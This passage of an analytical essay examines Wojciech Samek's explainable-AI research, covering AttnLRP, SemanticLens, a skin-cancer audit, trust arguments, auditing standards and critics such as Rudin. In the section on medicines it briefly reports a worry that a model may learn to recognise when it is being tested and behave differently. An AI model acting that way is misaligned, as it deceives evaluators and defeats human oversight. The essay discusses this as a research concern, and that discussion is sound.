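For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If one unit of relevance arrives at the first weight, the first score receives 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and the second receives nothing. The other 0.73 goes to the bias, so relevance is conserved only if we count the bias.

Normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their overall size. Doubling all the inputs leaves the output almost unchanged, so the same treatment would lose more than 99 per cent of the relevance to the bias. AttnLRP instead holds the divisor constant and passes the relevance through intact. Ali and others had already used this as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues derived it from deep Taylor decomposition.

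They tested faithfulness by removing tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the gap between the two curves. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia with Llama 2, a language model from 2023, AttnLRP scored 10.93, compared with 9.79 for the strongest rival and 7.85 for the 2022 version of LRP. On an image transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the 2022 version 2.53, but the 2022 version scored 6.06 when it also used the gamma rule. The gamma rule, rather than the new treatment of attention, therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain on images.

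A year later, the group's own comparison gave less uniform results. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a test from about 29,000 samples in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. A good explanation should assign its relevance to the verb's subject. One competing method was ALTI-Logit, which also divides up the output but doesn't trace relevance back through the layers between the attention blocks. The table gives the share of cases in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

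| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| LRP, attention held constant | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

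AttnLRP was clearly the best on Llama 3, but on GPT-2 it did worse than the older LRP it was meant to improve on. Arras and colleagues could not explain this, since the two models have mostly similar components. The test assumes that when a model picks the right verb, it does so because of the subject, though it might use another cue. Still, practitioners can't assume that AttnLRP will work well on one model because it did on another.

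Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP is the same as gradient times input on a network with a few quantities held constant. Computing it this way is 1.5 to 2 times faster. When those quantities were not held constant, gradient times input was close to random on GPT-2.

Others have also criticised the use of LRP on transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that it fails to attribute relevance to a token's position, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how its results differ from those of the simpler test of removing one token at a time.

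### Labelling every neuron

With CRP, a person has to look at example images and name each concept, which is impractical for thousands of neurons. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guest article in German, Samek wrote that the functions of individual neurons remain largely unclear. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a second model to name the concepts.

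SemanticLens collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly, typically 30, and uses CRP to crop away the irrelevant parts. It feeds the crops to a foundation model such as CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in one shared space, and averages the vectors to describe the neuron. To search for "watermark", SemanticLens measures how similar each neuron's vector is to the vector for that word, then subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty text.

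SemanticLens goes back to choosing examples by activation, which the CRP paper had criticised, but compensates by separately computing how relevant each neuron is to a given class. A search of an ImageNet network, for instance, found a neuron for people with dark skin, and the relevance scores showed that the network used it to recognise steel drums.

The shared space also lets researchers compare networks. One network had a single mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A more extensively trained version of the same architecture had a separate concept for the dog.

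To audit a model, people list the concepts it should and should not use. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the ImageNet class "ox" and found that the network relied on palm trees, carts and Indian people as well as on horns and fur. They then generated pictures that combined all three unwanted features but contained no ox. The network ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half of these pictures. They also examined 26 other classes and found relevant neurons for spurious or background features in all of them.

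### The skin-cancer audit

Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues translated the rule into concepts such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and audited a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. A photograph can't show change over time, so they used "crusty surface" in place of evolving. A version of CLIP trained on skin lesions supplied the descriptions.

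The network had neurons for several of the expected signs, including the blue-white veil. It also had neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers were slightly more relevant for melanoma.

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. One pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-last layer. The other retrained the network after deleting affected images and pasting artifacts onto others at random. Both improved accuracy on clean images, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. But when they gave clean images a reddish tint, the pruned network's accuracy on other lesions still fell by more than 20 per cent, and only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint.

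The audit found real faults, but they persisted after the neurons it labelled as faulty were removed, so other neurons must have carried much of the same information.

### How far can one trust a label or a relevance score?

A search can miss a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, because the average of its example images may match none of them. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this and found several such neurons in an ImageNet version of VGG-16, the architecture they audited for melanoma detection.

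They measure the problem by splitting a neuron's examples into two clusters and comparing them. In studies with more than 218 participants, this and their related measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. They also found that penalising activity during training produced more specialised neurons. For existing models, they suggest sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that re-express activations as many features, with only a few active at once. SemanticLens can label those features instead of neurons, but the paper's experiments did not try this.

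Labels also inherit the errors of the model that supplies them. If CLIP confuses two patterns, the audit will too. If CLIP shares a bias with the audited model, the bias may look like a valid concept. Dreyer and colleagues reply that foundation models keep improving, and that newer versions of CLIP matched human judgments of concept similarity more closely. They also have people inspect neurons that match no label. This helps when a label is missing, but not when a neuron gets a wrong label with high confidence, an error that laypeople are least able to notice in medicine.

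A third objection is that relevance doesn't prove causation. In the safe example, the watermark channels were highly relevant, yet the network did not depend on them to recognise the safe. Achtibat and colleagues learned this by switching off up to 20 channels and watching the network's confidence. They used the same kind of check in their AttnLRP work. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". When the researchers switched off a neuron associated with cold and amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Such interventions are the right way to answer the objection, but a few chosen examples don't validate relevance scores in general.

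Pruning is a more systematic test because it removes many low-relevance parts of a model. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) use LRP this way to shrink language models. They also use LRP to find circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a particular task, and to correct specific behaviours.

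*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) gives reason for caution about this approach. For models that reason step by step, the natural choice is to score components by their contribution to the answer token. Pruning by these scores destroyed reasoning accuracy but hardly changed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so the usual check would have missed the damage. The study also could not localize causal importance to groups of fewer than about 100 neurons because the effects of single neurons cancelled out, which is a problem for any method that explains a model one neuron at a time.

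### Is this the basis of mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, component by component, how a network computes its outputs. Samek regards methods such as CRP as its basis. LRP has assigned relevance to hidden neurons since 2015, and his keynote slides in INSTICC's *DeLTA 2025 KS 1 Presentation* (2025) list relevance values for every element of a network among LRP's advantages.

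As a historical account, though, the claim is too strong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) cites a different line of work: a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and others on circuits in image networks, and a 2023 study by Kevin Wang and others of the circuit GPT-2 uses to identify indirect objects. The 2020 essay predates CRP, and the CRP paper cites the series in which the essay appeared. When Dreyer and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability, they cite researchers at Anthropic. Arras and colleagues describe the causal study of circuits and the decomposition of outputs as separate lines of research, and recommend the second, their own, as more scalable.

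The two lines of research developed largely in parallel and have begun to merge. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites relevance patching, a 2025 method for finding circuits by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, Oliver Eberle, Ashkan Khakzar and Neel Nanda. *CRANE* (2026) uses the transformer rules from AttnLRP to estimate how much individual neurons contribute to a multilingual model's output in a particular language, as one part of a larger causal analysis.

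## Why does Samek say that trustworthy AI needs explanation?

Samek's argument about trust starts from the Clever Hans cases. In *Artificial intelligence*, the English version of his guest article, he points out that for years developers evaluated models only by performance metrics. Explanation methods then showed that some models with good scores used irrelevant cues, like the one that recognised horses by a copyright tag. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model solves its task in a sensible way, and people who want to rely on it also need to know how it reaches its answers.

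In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book they co-edited, Samek and Müller (2019) want explanations where one wrong decision can endanger a life or lose a lot of money, and above all where the system decides by itself, as in a self-driving car. They accept black boxes in phone cameras and online translation, where mistakes do little harm.

The premises are well supported, but the conclusion that nobody can justifiably trust a model without explanations goes a little further than they do. A better test, such as one using photographs without tags, would also have exposed the horse classifier's flaw, but nobody thought of such a test until the heatmaps highlighted the tags. Samek and Müller add that an explanation can sometimes expose a fault from a single image, whereas conventional testing needs a large dataset. This evidence supports the weaker claim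 that explanations are very useful for deciding what to test.

### We take medicines that nobody fully understands

In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *Explainable AI*, Samek says that the usual evaluations of AI missed the cheating. This is his answer to an objection he raises himself, that we could trust AI without understanding it, just as we take medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands because good trials show that they work.

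That answer shows that the tests were poor, but good tests might still be enough. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, while the horse classifier's test measured accuracy on photographs from the same source as its training data. Someone content with black boxes could ask for AI trials as strict as those for drugs.

Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for Model Science*, a position paper with Samek as last author, that tests cover only the conditions testers anticipate, while failures matter most in situations nobody anticipated. Testing also can't distinguish a model that is "genuinely aligned", meaning that it really behaves as people intend, from one that has learned to recognise when it is being tested. They concede that effective treatments sometimes come before understanding, as with aspirin, which people used for more than seven decades before anyone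 discovered how it works.

The point about unforeseen situations applies to medicines too, since rare side effects may appear only after approval. The point about recognising tests is stronger, because a pill can't recognise a trial and behave differently in it. This is a central worry about advanced AI, but Samek and his co-authors give it only one sentence and don't show that existing explanation methods could tell the two kinds of model apart.

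### The Airbus comparison

In the 2025 Fraunhofer HHI article *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, Samek compares a neural network to an airliner. An Airbus A340-600 has more than four million parts, and engineers must understand and document the function and reliability of each one so that they can check the whole aircraft and trust it. The role of individual neurons, however, has remained largely unclear, and Samek presents SemanticLens as a way to clarify it.

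The aircraft comparison supports inspecting a system's components as well as testing it, because nobody can fly an aircraft through every possible situation or give a network every possible image. It also clarifies who has to understand the components. A professor of medical ethics at Potsdam, quoted in Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin*, remarked that we don't need to be able to explain why planes fly to trust them. That is true of passengers, but they rely on engineers and inspectors who do understand the machine.

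The aircraft comparison works less well for individual parts. An inspector can compare a bolt with its drawing because engineers decide what a part is for before anyone makes it, but nobody specifies what a neuron should do. Training sets the neuron's weights, and SemanticLens describes afterwards what it responds to. Even an accurate description may not show an inspector whether the neuron is faulty. Neurons' functions are also less clearly separated than those of aircraft parts, which helps explain why pruning didn't fully repair the skin-cancer network.

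The skin-cancer audit partly solved the problem by using an outside specification, the dermatologists' ABCDE rule. This is possible where experts already agree on what a model should look for. It is hard to see what the equivalent list would be for a general-purpose language model.

### From explaining models to controlling them

The core of the argument predates the Airbus comparison. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Samek, Thomas Wiegand and Müller already called black boxes unacceptable in some medical uses and said that assigning legal responsibility for failures would require explanations. By 2022, Samek wanted to do more than explain models. In *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*, an interview with the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD, he said he used explainability to improve models and make them more robust, and ultimately hoped to develop mechanisms for checking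 them. That year he also co-edited the book *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI*.

Samek now divides the field's history into three waves, which the Fraunhofer article dates:

- From 2012 to 2018, researchers explained individual predictions, with methods such as LRP.
- From 2018 to 2023, they studied what models had learned internally. CRP belongs here, as does activation maximisation, which constructs the input that excites a neuron most.
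- Since 2023, they have sought a systematic account of every component, as with SemanticLens.

This account fits the history of his own group better than that of the whole field. Each wave features one of the group's methods, and activation maximisation is older than LRP. In their 2019 chapter, Samek and Müller had also presented explanations of neurons, single predictions and a model's overall strategies as types that exist side by side.

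Samek forecast in 2025 that research would move away from analysis after the fact in the coming years and make explanation a core part of how people interact with AI. In his guest article he also expects researchers to use their knowledge of individual components to control language models, for instance to stop them from hallucinating. Biecek and colleagues give a reason to doubt that control will follow from understanding. They note that current methods of steering a model often work without explaining why. Researchers can fix the value of one internal feature and watch the model's behaviour change, but they rarely understand how the feature causes the change.

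*The Case for Model Science* asks for a broader change in how researchers work. A forerunner that Samek wrote with Przemyslaw Biecek, *Model Science* (2025), had contrasted it with data science: the model stays constant, and researchers vary the data in order to study it. The 2026 paper divides this study into four tasks:

- Verify: check whether a model works reliably where people will use it.
- Explore: find out how it reaches its outputs.
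- Steer: change its behaviour without retraining.
- Refine: find out how training and adaptation shape its behaviour.

Biecek and colleagues complain that interest in a model drops as soon as another beats it on a leaderboard, even if millions of people still use it. They want conferences to treat an audit of one important model as no less significant than a new method, and they want a public repository of findings that is independent of any commercial lab. Their best argument is that knowledge of mechanisms lasts. Researchers studying GPT-2 found induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated pattern. This finding is still relevant to later models, although the benchmarks that GPT-2 mastered in 2019 are no longer useful.

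### What he asks of auditors

Samek helped write two white papers with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the TÜV association, whose members inspect things such as cars and lifts. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) found no generally accepted standards or tools for auditing AI, although the law requires guarantees for older technology such as aircraft control software. It recommended investing in research and, in the meantime, choosing favourable conditions, which can mean restricting the task, using a simpler model or not using AI at all.

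They gave explanation a modest role. It had exposed biases in large image datasets, but a heatmap helps little if the inputs mean nothing to people. The existing methods were also not designed to show how several areas of an image jointly produce a decision.

A year later, Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) proposed a "Certification Readiness Matrix" in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*. It scores from 0 to 10 how well auditors can check each aspect of a system at each stage of its life. Traceability and risk management scored best, while security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most further work. They described the scores as rough estimates based on their own intuition. They wanted audit methods for the EU's AI Act within two to three years, but thought breakthroughs enabling full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

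In the German white paper *Nachvollziehbare KI*, Samek and Schmid (2025), with further co-authors, consider the people who receive explanations. BIFOLD's *New Whitepaper on XAI* summarises the white paper's guiding question as who should be told what, how and for what purpose. The white paper discusses seven invented people, including a model architect, a certifier and an ordinary consumer. A developer needs information that helps improve the system, while a loan applicant wants to know which factors counted in the bank's decision.

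Samek and Schmid also write that a complete explanation of a complex AI system is unrealistic and not always necessary, since people often fail to explain their own decisions well. This is sensible, but it is a much lower standard than in the Airbus comparison, where engineers have to account for every part.

### What the law requires

Samek also cites the AI Act as a reason for explainability, because it requires transparency in certain applications. It does, but it doesn't prescribe the methods he works on, and according to the white paper, the term "explainable AI" doesn't appear in it. Article 13(1) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in them.

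Data protection law also supports the case for explanation. Samek and Müller said in 2019 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained a right to explanation, but thought it unclear how this would work in practice. The white paper cites a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lets people demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind an automated result. Neither law mentions heatmaps or neurons, and a simple model with good documentation might satisfy them better than a complex one with an elaborate explanation.

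### Can explanations produce scientific knowledge?

Samek also values explanation because it can lead to discoveries. He and Müller argue that scientists often care less about a prediction than about the features behind it. That was one reason scientists long preferred linear models, whose weights they could read directly. Explanation methods let them learn from more powerful networks too.

Fabian Horst, working with Lapuschkin, Samek, Müller and Wolfgang Schöllhorn, tried this on human walking in *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* (2018). They trained networks to recognise people by their gait and used LRP to find which joint angles and ground forces identified each person, and at what point in the stride. The results show what distinguishes a person's walk for a particular network, but not why the person walks that way. A different network might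 rely on other features.

Samek's more impressive example is a new structural class of antibiotics, which Felix Wong, James Collins and others discovered without his group's involvement. Wong and colleagues used neural networks to predict which compounds would kill bacteria, then identified the chemical substructures behind the predictions, which helped them choose which compounds to test. Experiments in the laboratory and in mice showed that the compounds worked.

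Two papers from June 2026 deal with this gap. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) question whether explaining a model leads to understanding the phenomenon it was trained on. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish interpretability, which concerns a model's inner workings, from explainability, which concerns whether physicists can connect the model to what they know about the world. Samek's favourite example supports the distinction, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of the horse classifier teaches us only about copyright tags, not horses.

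### Why not use a model that people can read?

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes used for such decisions perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. She says developers should instead build models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

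Samek and Schmid's white paper partly answers Rudin by noting that regressions and decision trees are also hard to interpret once they include many variables, so explanation methods can help with "transparent" models too. That is true, but it doesn't answer her main point. A short decision tree shows its actual calculation, whereas an LRP heatmap depends on the choice of propagation rule. The 2021 white paper also recommended simpler models where the task allows them, which is closer to Rudin's position.

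How much this matters depends on whether a readable model can match the black box's accuracy. Someone who wants to score loan applications from a table of twenty figures should at least try to build one, and Rudin is right that the burden of proof lies with those who don't. Her case is harder to make for language models. People already use them on an enormous scale and they have no obvious readable substitute, so the realistic choice is often between an imperfect explanation and none.

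### False reassurance in medicine

Even where a black box is unavoidable, an explanation may make matters worse by giving people unwarranted confidence. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar case that year. In a passage quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they call the result "ersatz understanding", in which people believe they understand the black box better although the decision still comes from its opaque calculation.

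Ute Schmid, who later wrote the 2025 white paper with Samek, found this plausible. She told the Science Media Center that explanations can create unjustified trust and tempt people to approve decisions without scrutiny. The user study of CRP gives that worry some support, since its most confident group did little better than guessing.

Samek has a good reply to Ghassemi and colleagues' objection for part of his programme. Biecek and colleagues distinguish "BLUE" explanations, which justify decisions to users and build their trust, from "RED" ones, which experts use to question a model and find its faults. The objection concerns explanations for individual patients. It has much less force against an expert who compares thousands of heatmaps before a hospital uses the model, then checks any suspicion by experiment.

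But Samek has also defended the other kind. He and Müller wrote in 2019 that an AI system should explain its findings to a doctor in detail, as a radiologist does in a report. They also wrote that explanations usually make patients "feel better", even when they lack the medical knowledge to check the decision. The critics fear explanations that comfort people without helping them notice a mistake.
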